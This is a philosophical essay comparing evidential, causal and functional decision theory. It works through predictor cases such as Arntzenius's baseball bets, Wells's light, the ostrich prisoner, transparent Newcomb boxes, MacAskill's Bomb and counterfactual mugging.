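Given only these details, both theories recommend betting on the Yankees, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, compared with −0.7 for the other bet. But just before Mary chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win or lose the bet she is about to place.

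Suppose she hears "you will win". Given that she bets on the Yankees, they will win and she will gain $1. Given that she bets on the Red Sox, they will win and she will gain $2. If she hears "you will lose", the same reasoning gives −$2 for the Yankees and −$1 for the Red Sox. So EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. The Yankees still win 90% of the games, so her average is

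0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7

According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT will ignore the announcements, bet on the Yankees every time, and gain an average of 70 cents a game. If one-boxers can fairly ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, the follower of CDT can fairly ask Mary the same question.

Earlier in the paper, Arntzenius describes Harry, who faces the same two bets without a predictor. Harry could divide the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", notice that the Red Sox bet pays better in both, and take it. That would be a mistake like the student's, because whether he wins depends on which bet he places. Yankees bets win 90% of the time, and Red Sox bets win 10%. EDT normally avoids this mistake by using the probability of winning given each bet. Once Mary has heard "you will win", though, that probability is 1 for both bets, so EDT recommends the Red Sox bet, which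 would have been foolish for Harry.

### Foiling the predictor

Ahmed and Price raise two objections. The first is that the case is subtly incoherent. It draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's point about foiling a known prediction. If a person knows what someone has predicted about her and is free to act as she likes, she can try to make the prediction false. If she sometimes succeeds, the predictor isn't perfect. If something always prevents her, she isn't free in the way a decision problem assumes.

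Mary could foil an announcement about her bet even though she doesn't control the games. Suppose she plans to bet on the Yankees if she hears "you will win" and on the Red Sox if she hears "you will lose". In a game that the Red Sox are going to win, the first announcement would lead her to bet on the Yankees and lose, and the second would lead her to bet on the Red Sox and win, so neither announcement would be true. If she reverses the plan, the same thing happens in every game that the Yankees are going to win. No predictor could be perfect with a player who was free to adopt either plan, unless her bets influenced the games, in which case CDT would have to take that influence into account too.

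Arntzenius's defenders can answer that his story is about Mary, who adopts neither plan and bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears. A predictor who knows this and who will win can truthfully say "you will lose" before 90% of the games and "you will win" before the rest. A player who always bets on the Yankees is just as easy to predict. So the series of bets that Arntzenius describes could happen.

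This answer is incomplete, however, because EDT's advice depends on how the predictor works out the announcements. If Mary thinks he bases them on the results and her habit of backing the Red Sox, she can infer from "you will lose" that the Yankees will win, even if she now breaks the habit. EDT then recommends the Yankees after "you will lose" and the Red Sox after "you will win". She would win every bet, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = $1.10, and 90% of the announcements would be false. Arntzenius's result requires Mary to believe that the announcement is true given either bet, including the one she never places, just as the predictor in Newcomb's problem must be accurate for each act.

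Making the predictor fallible doesn't help much. If the announcement is equally likely to be right whichever bet she places, EDT recommends the Red Sox as long as the probability that it is right is above about 0.946. But a predictor can't be right in more than 90% of games against a player who bets on the Yankees after "you will win" and on the Red Sox after "you will lose".

A better repair is to explain why the announcement would track her actual bet. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, discusses a similar case in which one Christmas present contains a toy and another contains coal. An oracle with news from the future tells you that the present you are going to put a sticker on contains the toy. Your later action and the contents of the presents cause the oracle's statement. Gallow notes that the prophecy might not influence how you make up your mind, in which case it can be true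 without contradiction. If Mary's predictor gets his information in this way, she has a reason to trust it given either bet. Dummett's point therefore shows that the case needs some unusual background and a player who won't try to foil the predictor, but not that no completion is possible.

### Which bets to average

Ahmed and Price's second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells explains it by separating what Mary knows before an announcement from what she knows after it. Before it, she expects Yankees bets to do better, but EDT doesn't yet recommend the Red Sox. Once she has heard it, EDT recommends the Red Sox, but among people who have heard the same thing, those who back the Red Sox do better:

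| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10% of games) | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |

Red Sox bettors do worse overall than Yankees bettors only because they hear bad news nine times as often. On this view, comparing the overall averages is like blaming the hospital's drug for the deaths of patients who were already severely ill.

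A causalist can reply that the patients' severity was settled before anyone chose a treatment, whereas the announcement depends partly on Mary's bet. If she hears "you will lose", the Red Sox must be about to win if she bets on the Yankees, and the Yankees must be about to win if she bets on the Red Sox. Comparing the two bets after the same announcement therefore means comparing them in games with different results. Betting on the Yankees is $2 better than betting on the Red Sox in any game the Yankees are going to win, and $4 worse in any game they are going to lose. Since the Yankees win 90% of the time, the average advantage of betting on them is $1.40, which is the gap between the two bets' overall averages.

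Mary's losses don't count against EDT under Ahmed's rule of comparing only people who have the same information, but Schwarz's charge of circularity applies here too. Ahmed and Price have found a consistent way to count one-boxers' winnings in favour of EDT while ignoring Mary's losses, but a causalist doesn't have to accept it.

The case also raises a difficulty for EDT that doesn't depend on averages. Before the announcement, Mary values betting on the Yankees at 0.7 and on the Red Sox at −0.7. She also knows that either announcement will make her value the Red Sox bet $1 more than the Yankees bet. Elsewhere in his paper, Arntzenius objects to EDT because it allows such reversals. He thinks a rational person's present valuation of an act should equal the valuation she expects to have after learning more. If Mary thinks the two announcements equally likely, she expects her valuation of the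 Yankees bet to fall from 0.7 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. An evidentialist can reply that new information often changes which act is best, but this is less convincing when either announcement would change Mary's mind in the same direction.

### What CDT recommends after the announcement

Arntzenius's figure of +0.7 for CDT also depends on an assumption about the bettor. Let y be the credence in a Yankees win that a follower of CDT has after hearing an announcement. For him,

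U(bet on the Yankees) = y − 2(1 − y) = 3y − 2
U(bet on the Red Sox) = −y + 2(1 − y) = 2 − 3y

CDT recommends the Yankees if y is above 2/3. Arntzenius leaves y at 0.9, which gives 0.7 and −0.7. But a bettor who trusts the announcement can't always do that, because it connects the result of the game with his own bet. Let b be his credence, after the announcement, that he will bet on the Yankees. If he has heard "you will win", the Yankees will win exactly if he bets on them, so y = b. If he has heard "you will lose", they will win exactly if he doesn't, so y = 1 − b. CDT's advice is therefore:

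- after "you will win", bet on the Yankees only if b is above 2/3;
- after "you will lose", bet on the Yankees only if b is below 1/3.

Arntzenius states without qualification in the main text that the causalist "will always bet on the Yankees". A footnote adds that this bettor doesn't know he follows CDT and has "no credences about which bet he will take out". So Arntzenius saw that the claim needed an assumption.

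A weaker assumption would have been enough. Suppose the bettor initially thinks that he is equally likely to place either bet and that his choice is independent of the game. After hearing "you will lose", he is 90% confident that the Yankees will win and 90% confident that he will bet on the Red Sox, so y = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which satisfies the condition. After "you will win", y and b are both 0.9. More generally, CDT recommends betting on the Yankees after both announcements if his initial credence that he will do so is between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 0.18 and 0.82).

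But someone who knows that he follows CDT, and has worked out what it recommends, shouldn't have credences like these. If he is sure that he will bet on the Yankees and is told "you will lose", he concludes that the Red Sox will win, so CDT recommends betting on the Red Sox. If he then becomes sure that he will follow that advice, CDT recommends the Yankees again. Either bet is therefore unstable, since it looks worse than the other once he is confident of placing it. If he is told "you will win", CDT recommends whichever bet he is already confident of placing, which may be the one on the Red Sox.

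Lewis, himself a causalist, wouldn't have insisted that y stays at 0.9 because an announcement can't change the Yankees' chances, as Price (2011) points out in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. Lewis held that credences should normally match known chances, but made an exception for anyone with direct evidence of the outcome, such as a view of it in a crystal ball. Gallow has a simpler example. You can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle tells you that it will land tails. Gallow thinks that the chance of heads is still 50%, but that under CDT, properly formulated, you should refuse the bet. Mary's announcement is about her bet and the game together, so how far it should move y depends on what the bettor expects to do.

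Wells tries to rescue the case by letting people pay a small fee before the series to stop the predictor's announcements. An evidentialist who can foresee her own choices pays, because she expects to gain 70 cents a game without the announcements and lose 70 cents a game with them. A causalist who could count on backing the Yankees after every announcement would save the fee and end up richer, but Wells proves that a causalist who knows how he chooses can't count on this, for the reason just given about "you will lose". He also pays the fee and ends up no better off than the evidentialist.

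### Wells's fair coin and the light

Wells therefore constructs a case in which CDT's advice doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. It extends his coin-toss example, with the same $6,000 cheque or $4,000 bill in a box that a player can take for free or pay $3,000 for. Wells adds a predictor, who arrives after the toss and forecasts whether she will pay for the box. The predictor then sets a light, using these rules:

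| | Predictor forecasts that she pays for the box | Predictor forecasts that she takes it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | on or off, by the toss of a second fair coin | on |
| Bill in the box | off | on or off, by the toss of a second fair coin |

The player may look at the light before she decides about the box. She must pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

Take a perfectly reliable predictor. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast this, and the box must contain the cheque. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, it contains the cheque with probability 2/3. So

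V(pay | on) = 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000
V(free | on) = 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 ≈ 2,667

If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly contains the bill. If she pays for it, the probability of the cheque is 1/3, so

V(pay | off) = 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000 ≈ −3,667
V(free | off) = −4,000

Once she has seen the light, EDT recommends paying $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing. Wells shows that this still holds if the predictor is 99% reliable, and the same calculation gives the same result for any reliability above about 97%.

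Before the agent looks at the light, the box is equally likely to contain the cheque or the bill whatever she does with it, so taking it for free is worth an average of $1,000 and paying for it is worth an average of −$2,000. Eva, an evidentialist who foresees her own choices, wants to take it for free but knows that she will pay for it if she sees the light. She therefore pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. Casey, a causalist, looks at the light and takes the box for free, since doing so is $3,000 better than paying for it whatever is inside. She gains an average of $1,000.

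Wells has clearly fixed the calculation for CDT. Taking the box for free is better under every dependency hypothesis, so CDT's advice is stable whatever Casey expects about herself. The first coin also gives Eva and Casey the same chance of a cheque, which removes the inequality that Wells blamed for one-boxers' wealth.

A player could still foil this predictor by paying for the box whenever the light was on and taking it for free whenever it was off. No method of forecasting could then be right more than half the time. But neither theory recommends that plan. A follower of EDT who looks will pay whether the light is on or off, and a follower of CDT will always take the box for free, so the predictor can be reliable about both. He also doesn't need to foresee a chance event, because the first coin has already landed when he arrives.

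The objection about averages is harder to answer. Among players who see the light on, those who pay for the box average about $333 more than those who take it for free, and the same is true among players who see it off. Those who pay do worse overall because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, while the others see it on three quarters of the time. If it is fair for Ahmed and Price to compare people with the same information in the baseball case, it is fair to do so here.

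Wells's argument is about the loss Eva foresees before looking, but EDT and CDT agree at that stage. Looking is worth $1,000 to anyone who expects to take the box for free afterwards, and −$2,000 to anyone who expects to pay for it. Deciding without looking is worth −$1,000 to both. So an evidentialist who somehow expected to take the box for free would look, and, as Weatherson notes, a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would pay the fee. The theories give different advice only after the agent has seen the light, and by then people with the same information do better by following EDT.

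In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) similarly argues that Wells hasn't described any single decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causalists with the same opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example, and says that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each.

Wells considers another defence, that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself to a plan. If she could write "look, then take the box for free" on a card and have someone else carry it out, EDT would recommend that plan, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either, so the inability to do so can't explain why Casey does better. He adds that letting players bind themselves changes the case, and that doing well in the new case doesn't excuse bad advice in the original.

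That seems right, since Eva has to spend money to protect herself from a later choice that her own theory will recommend, and Casey doesn't. But Mary's bets already involved the same reversal, and Eva's case adds only that she is paying to avoid it. Someone who thinks a rational agent's preferences shouldn't reverse so predictably has a good argument against EDT. Someone who judges each choice only by the information available at the time can reply that Eva chose well twice and was unlucky in the problem she faced.

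Weatherson designed his own game to avoid the complaint about different expectations. A player sees how a fair coin landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted her plan but hasn't seen the coin, and he uses what she says to guess how it landed. After heads, every theory recommends "Up", which earns her 40 units if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if he doesn't, while "Down" earns nothing. After tails, "Up" is worth 34 on average if the demon predicted it, and "Down" is worth 44 if he predicted that, so EDT recommends "Down". A player who follows EDT therefore always reveals how the coin landed and never wins the 400. She averages 42, compared with 127 for a player who says "Up" every time.

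In this game, followers of the two theories agree about what to say when the coin lands heads, and they have the same beliefs when it lands tails. But the evidentialist loses in the rounds that land heads, when she says what everyone else would say. Although having her plan leads to this loss, it is hard to blame the loss on her choice after tails.

### A prisoner who pays for bad news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) look for a single choice in which EDT's advice is plainly foolish. They take up Lewis's complaint that EDT endorses managing the news, and so "commends the ostrich as rational". They don't think Newcomb's problem proves Lewis right, partly because people can take one box for other reasons. Functional decision theory, for example, evaluates a choice by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure produced it, including when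 a predictor runs the same procedure. It recommends taking one box without treating the choice as good news.

In their case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin in private. They will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. While he waits, a light flashes once in each of two rounds. After tails, each flash is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. After heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first round, so he can't tell which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red flash.

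If John doesn't pay, the flash is ordinary evidence, and his credence that the coin landed tails is 0.9. If he does pay, he must also pay in the other round. The red flash might then come from a device he rigged, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Paying is therefore good news about the coin, although it doesn't affect how the coin landed.

This reasoning depends on a disputed question about evidence. Some philosophers hold that finding out what is happening "now" should change a person's beliefs about the world only if it rules out some way the world might be. On their view, John has learned only that at least one flash is red. His credence in tails is then 0.495/0.59, or about 0.84, whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his dollar. The first version of the case does not settle this question about evidence, so it does not determine what EDT recommends.

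Isaacs and Levinstein think that most philosophers reject this view of evidence, but they also change the case so that it doesn't matter whether the view is correct. They borrow a device from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum: a second fair coin determines whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John then can't have the same experience twice, and he learns from a dim red flash only that one of his flashes is dim and red.

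To see the effect of paying, imagine 2,000 prisoners in John's position, for half of whom the first coin landed tails:

| | Tails: prisoners who see a dim red flash | Heads: prisoners who see a dim red flash | Share of these whose coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pay when they see red | 945 | 145 | 86.7% |
| None pay | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The figure of 945 is the total from two groups of 500. In the group where the dim flash comes first, 450 see it red. In the group where it comes second, 450 have already seen red and rigged the device, and 45 of the other 50 see red anyway. The same reasoning gives 145, with 50 from the first group and 95 from the second.

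John's credence that the kidnappers will torture him is therefore about 0.867 if he pays and 0.9 if he doesn't. Paying costs him at most $2 over the two rounds, so EDT recommends it as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him. CDT recommends keeping the money, because the coin has already landed. Functional decision theory also recommends keeping it, since John's decision procedure doesn't influence the coin either.

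The kidnappers torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay. If all the prisoners pay, they spend an average of $1.09 each, and all they get is 180 extra red flashes, half of them dim. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people a day before they get a migraine. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. They note that EDT wouldn't recommend paying this fee, since paying leaves the risk of a migraine unchanged. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

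John's case avoids several defects of the earlier ones. Nobody has to predict his choice or the result of a bet. He doesn't know what he did in the other round, so he can't set out to do the opposite. Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a version with twins who are sure to choose alike, for readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality. And unlike Eva, John isn't protecting himself from a bad choice he would make later.

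Isaacs and Levinstein reject Wells's case because his two agents have different credences about what they will do. John's credences also depend on what he expects himself to do. If he knows that he follows EDT, he is 86.7% confident of torture, and if he knows that he follows CDT, he is 90% confident. But this matters less than it did for Eva, because John should pay according to EDT and should not according to CDT, whatever he expects himself to do.

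They also claim that there is no good sense in which evidentialists do better here, which goes a little too far. Evidentialists do better by Ahmed's standard, since among prisoners who have seen a dim red flash, the kidnappers torture 86.7% of those who pay and 90% of those who don't. An evidentialist could cite these figures just as one-boxers cite their winnings. But paying lowers the percentage only by adding 45 prisoners for each outcome of the coin toss to the group, without sparing anyone. If Ahmed's standard counts this as doing better, that is a reason to doubt the standard, and with it his way of excluding Mary's losses.

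This makes the ostrich case a stronger objection to EDT than the baseball bets or Wells's coin. An evidentialist can still accept that John should pay, but many people who favour one box in Newcomb's problem would find that hard to believe. An evidentialist could instead add a requirement like Jeffrey's, that an agent choose an act that still looks best once she has decided on it. Once John had decided to pay, he would already have the good news and would do better to keep the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that such a requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they object that it sometimes forbids every available act. They add that their target is EDT without it.

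They also say that the tickle defense can't help John, because the relevant evidence is what he actually chooses, not an inclination he might notice beforehand. Because they stipulate that he is certain to choose alike in both rounds, paying now still means that he pays whenever he sees red, whatever he learns about his fears or habits. If he were only fairly sure of this, because the same fears and habits probably influence him in both rounds, noticing them could weaken the connection between his two choices. At the figures given, paying can lower his credence in torture by at most 3.3 percentage points, so with a small enough loss at stake, even a slight weakening would make EDT recommend keeping the dollar.

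## Transparent boxes and perfect predictors

Mary heard a forecast about her bet before she placed it. A well-known variant of Newcomb's problem gives the player similar advance notice by making both boxes transparent, so she can see the $1,000 and whether the million is there. The predictor decides whether to put the million there by the same rule as before.

Her choice can now depend on what she sees, so a complete plan, or policy, has to cover both possibilities. There are four policies:

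| Policy | Predictor forecasts one box, so she sees the million | Predictor forecasts two boxes, so she sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Takes one: forecast true | Takes one: forecast false |
| Always take both | Takes both: forecast false | Takes both: forecast true |
| Take both if full, one if empty | Takes both: forecast false | Takes one: forecast false |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Takes one: forecast true | Takes both: forecast true |

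If she always takes one box or always takes both, exactly one forecast comes true, and a good predictor will make it. If she takes both when the box is full and one when it is empty, no forecast can come true. If she takes one when it is full and both when it is empty, either forecast comes true, but she leaves with $1,000,000 if the forecast was one box and $1,000 if it was both.

"The predictor is always right" therefore doesn't fully specify how to fill the boxes. No predictor could be right about the contrary player, who takes both boxes if the big one is full and only the big one if it is empty. The rule also doesn't determine whether to fill the big box for a player who does the reverse.

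The contrary player makes the forecast false, just as Mary could have made her announcement false, and knowing more about the player wouldn't help the predictor. A commenter on *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a forum post about what such stories leave out, points out that a predictor could know how someone would respond to each possible forecast and still be unable to give her a true one.

### Repairing the story

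The usual repair is to change what the predictor forecasts. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, which follows a suggestion of Gary Drescher's, the predictor forecasts what the player would take if she saw the million, and fills the box if it forecasts that she would take only that box. Every policy determines what she would take in that case. The contrary player finds the box empty, takes only that box and leaves with nothing. Her choice doesn't make the forecast false, because the forecast was only about what she would do if the box were full.

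The predictor could instead forecast what she would take if she saw an empty box, and put in the million if the answer is one box. With a predictor who makes no mistakes, the players would win these amounts:

| Policy | Forecast is about a full box | Forecast is about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |
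| Take one if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The contrary policy is the worst under the first rule and the best under the second, so anyone comparing policies by their winnings has to state which rule applies.

Another repair, which *Characterising Decision Theories* attributes to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, is to exclude players who follow the contrary policy. Followers of EDT or CDT can still play, since neither theory recommends that policy. But the story also needs a rule for players who would make either forecast come true.

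Allowing the predictor to make mistakes isn't enough by itself. A predictor who forecasts the contrary player's actual choice is wrong about her every time, so such a predictor can't be perfect, or even 99% accurate about each player. An overall accuracy of 99% is still possible if no more than 1% of players are like her. However, a perfect predictor who forecasts how players would respond to a full box never shows the million to anyone who would take both boxes, so a story in which such a player sees it needs a predictor who sometimes makes mistakes.

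### Functional decision theory

Once the player can see the million, EDT and CDT both tell her to take both boxes. Her choice no longer gives her any evidence about the contents, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. Both theories also recommend both boxes if she sees that there is no million. If the predictor is 99% accurate about how players would respond to a full box, followers of either theory average

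0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

while players who take one box if it is full and both if it is empty average $990,010. Evidentialists who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich now have to answer the same question. Schwarz thinks that taking both boxes is rational here, because it guarantees an extra $1,000, although almost everyone who takes one ends up with a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject this answer in *Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that turns an agent's beliefs, goals and observations into an act. An agent who follows FDT chooses the output that would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048 because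 they compute the same sum. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the player computes the same function that she does. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link between the forecast and the choice subjunctive dependence.

Let F be the player's decision function and x what she observes. FDT recommends the act a that maximizes

E[V | do(F(x) = a)]

where V is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting the function's output by a hypothetical intervention. Everything that depends on the function changes with it, including the forecast, while everything else stays the same. A lesion doesn't work out what Susan will decide, so FDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke.

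Suppose that the player sees the million, and let q be her credence that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. With 99% accuracy, FDT gives these scores:

Take one: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q
Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q

Taking one box scores higher for every q. The calculation doesn't condition on the million in front of her. To evaluate taking both boxes, she imagines that her function had output "take both", in which case she would probably be looking at an empty box.

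Yudkowsky and Soares also use a conditional forecast of this kind against EDT, in a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains this rule. The case is coherent, because the predictor only has to forecast her response to one particular letter. Once she has received it, paying would make her certain that she has no termites, and refusing would make her certain that she has them. EDT therefore recommends paying, even if she knows her own desires perfectly. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. As with the prisoner who pays to rig a light, comparing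 payers with refusers among people who get the letter is misleading, because payers with termites never get it.

Applying FDT, unlike applying EDT, requires knowing how the predictor works. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't work out anyone's decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, even if they are opaque. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a reply to MacAskill, accepts this result. FDT should give the same advice about Neal's predictor, who sorts people into categories. A story that gives only the predictor's accuracy is therefore underdescribed for FDT.

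MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It may be computing a different function, or its makers may use the sign differently. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for discovering subjunctive dependence from observation, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

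### An infallible predictor with an opaque box

With an opaque box, the player can't adjust her choice to the contents. She can only plan to take one box or to take both, and each plan makes exactly one forecast true, so a predictor can be right about every player without contradiction.

The predictor's certain success doesn't take away her choice either. She is sure that the forecast matches what she will do, but she doesn't know what the forecast is, and she may not yet know what she will do. She can still compare the two acts and decide between them. Neal stipulates that players are free to reconsider in the ordinary sense of "free", which is compatible with their choices being determined.

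Certainty rules out two of the four original outcomes, leaving with $1,001,000 and leaving with nothing. CDT's calculation that taking two boxes is worth $1,000 more still relies on those outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious flaw. They imagine asking a causalist who has just left with $1,000 what would have happened if he had taken one box. He answers that he would have got nothing, which describes a case where a perfect predictor made a mistake.

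Whether this is a flaw depends on what "infallible" means. It may mean only that the predictor is never in fact wrong. A friend might correctly guess every film you choose this year, but would have guessed wrong once if you had chosen differently. If the predictor is infallible only in this sense, the causalist's answer is consistent, and CDT recommends two boxes. But if the predictor would have been right whatever the player took, the million would be there if she took one box and absent if she took both. Versions of CDT that rely on what would happen if she acted differently then recommend one box, provided they count the million's presence or absence as an effect of her choice.

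The effect would have to be on the past. Neal reports that McKay (2004) wondered whether a player in this position might have reason to think she could influence the predictor's earlier act. McKay decided that backward causation raised too many new problems, and considered the possibility of cheating instead.

A predictor who merely happens never to be wrong is the end of a series that runs through 99% and 99.9% accuracy. EDT favours one box by $979,000 at 99%, by $997,000 at 99.9% and by $999,000 at 100%, while CDT favours two boxes by $1,000 throughout. A predictor who would have been right whatever the player did is not the limit of this series, because making mistakes rarer doesn't make the contents of the box depend on the player's choice. Someone who takes both boxes at 99.9% and only one at 100% therefore needs a reason other than the small increase in accuracy. Neal has one, because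 he thinks that accuracy close to 100% would require simulating the player, who might then be the simulation.

Nozick made the predictor in his story almost certain to be right, but not infallible. As Neal notes, Nozick also explicitly declined to consider influence backwards in time. Under these stipulations, all four outcomes are possible and the boxes' contents are settled before the player chooses, as the argument for taking both boxes requires.

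### A player who tosses a coin

Some people think a player can prove the story inconsistent by tossing a fair coin to decide, since nobody could forecast her choice more than half the time. But a predictor who can foresee what a human brain will do may also be able to foresee how a coin will land. If it can't, it won't be right about everyone who might play, but it may still be right about nearly everyone who does. Even if 2% of players toss coins, a predictor who is right about all the others has an accuracy of

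0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99

The coin example therefore refutes only the claim that a predictor who can't foresee chance events would always be right about every player. The contrary player with transparent boxes is a harder problem, because even a predictor who knows how every coin will land would get her wrong.

### The Bomb case

In MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, the agent also learns what the predictor forecast. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn her slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times. The predictor left a note saying that the simulation took Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left.

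According to MacAskill, EDT and CDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left, even though the woman knows that she will burn if she takes Left. He thinks any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the best outcome. In his view, FDT's recommendation violates this principle.

The story doesn't specify whether the simulated woman also read a note. If she saw only the two boxes, then what the real woman does after reading about the bomb has no bearing on what the simulation did, and the real woman should take Right according to FDT. The best policy is to take Left unless a note reports a bomb. A woman with this policy will almost certainly find no bomb and pay nothing, because her simulation takes Left. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike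 Problems*, another defence of FDT, similarly complains that MacAskill added a note without working out how it changes the theory's advice.

MacAskill's conclusion follows if the simulation read the same note. If the woman would take Left after reading it, the simulation almost certainly took Left too, in which case the predictor put no bomb there. Let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. A policy of taking Left after reading the note costs her D/10²⁴ on average, and one of taking Right costs her about $100, so FDT recommends Left as long as D is less than $10²⁶.

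The same commenter argues that the predictor in this version could not have such a low failure rate if it always left a truthful note, because a player could do the opposite of whatever the note predicted. This is the contrary player again, and the same repair works if the prediction is about what the woman would do if she read that there was a bomb in Left.

This repair makes the case coherent. The note alone doesn't prove that the predictor made a mistake, because the prediction was wrong only if the woman takes Left. If she takes Right, it was correct, and she was almost certain to find the note. Someone who takes Left will therefore find the note once in 10²⁴ times, and would never find it if the predictor were perfect.

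Defenders of FDT think this improbability matters. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* points out that people who would take Left save $100 in all the other cases. It quotes a comment comparing MacAskill's argument to calling plane crash victims morons for having boarded. But the passengers didn't know the plane would crash, whereas the woman has read about the bomb. A closer comparison would be a passenger who learns that her plane will crash and boards anyway because she is the kind of person who keeps to her travel plans.

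Another commenter argues that a description of the scene doesn't guarantee that it is real, because the woman's policy helps determine whether it happens. A critic answers that if something is happening to her, it is real. The critic's reading is enough for a counterexample, because the scene only has to be possible, and MacAskill stipulates that it occurs.

The extreme odds aren't essential. With a $1,000 fine in place of the bomb and a predictor that is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, compared with about $100 for Right, so FDT still recommends Left. One in a hundred people who follow this advice will read that Left carries the fine and knowingly pay $1,000 when they could have paid $100. The case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, where FDT's advice to leave $1,000 in plain view also violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

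*Critiques of FDT* offers a different defence. The woman can't know that she will burn, because she might be the simulation, in which case taking Left leads to an empty box for the real woman. If she takes this possibility seriously, MacAskill may be wrong about EDT as well. Among people who would take Left, almost everyone who reads the note is a simulation. Given that she takes Left, her credence that she is real could therefore be about 1 in 10²⁴, and EDT would recommend Left if she cared about the real woman. CDT would use her credence before choosing, and would recommend Right if that were 1/2.

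But this doesn't fully explain FDT's advice. One commenter suggests a predictor who studies the woman's brain without simulating her. FDT still recommends Left, but she no longer has much reason to think she might be a simulation.

It is also hard to imagine being as sure of the story as FDT's advice to take Left requires. Suppose burning is as bad for the woman as losing $10 million. If she has a credence of more than 1 in 100,000 that the bomb is there whatever her decision procedure recommends, she should take Right according to FDT. Some of the horror at taking Left may come from doubts like this, which readers are supposed to ignore. The version with the fine is a better test, because small doubts don't change FDT's advice there.

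*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* holds that a decision theory should produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime, even if it sometimes recommends a strange act. MacAskill objects that this standard evaluates procedures, while EDT and CDT evaluate acts, so FDT would not be their rival. Before the predictor acts, the woman has good reason to want to be someone who would take Left. But FDT also tells her to take Left after she has read the note, and it is hard to see that as good advice. A defender of FDT has to reject Guaranteed Payoffs, and the improbability of the scene is not a good enough reason to.

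### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid after tails. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. She can no longer gain anything by paying, so EDT and CDT recommend refusing. FDT recommends paying, because a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

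That figure is calculated as if the toss were still undecided. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks why the player should evaluate her policy from just before the toss rather than from her first conscious moment, the beginning of the universe, or the moment when Omega asks for the money. The story also leaves out when she settled on a policy and whether she can still change it.

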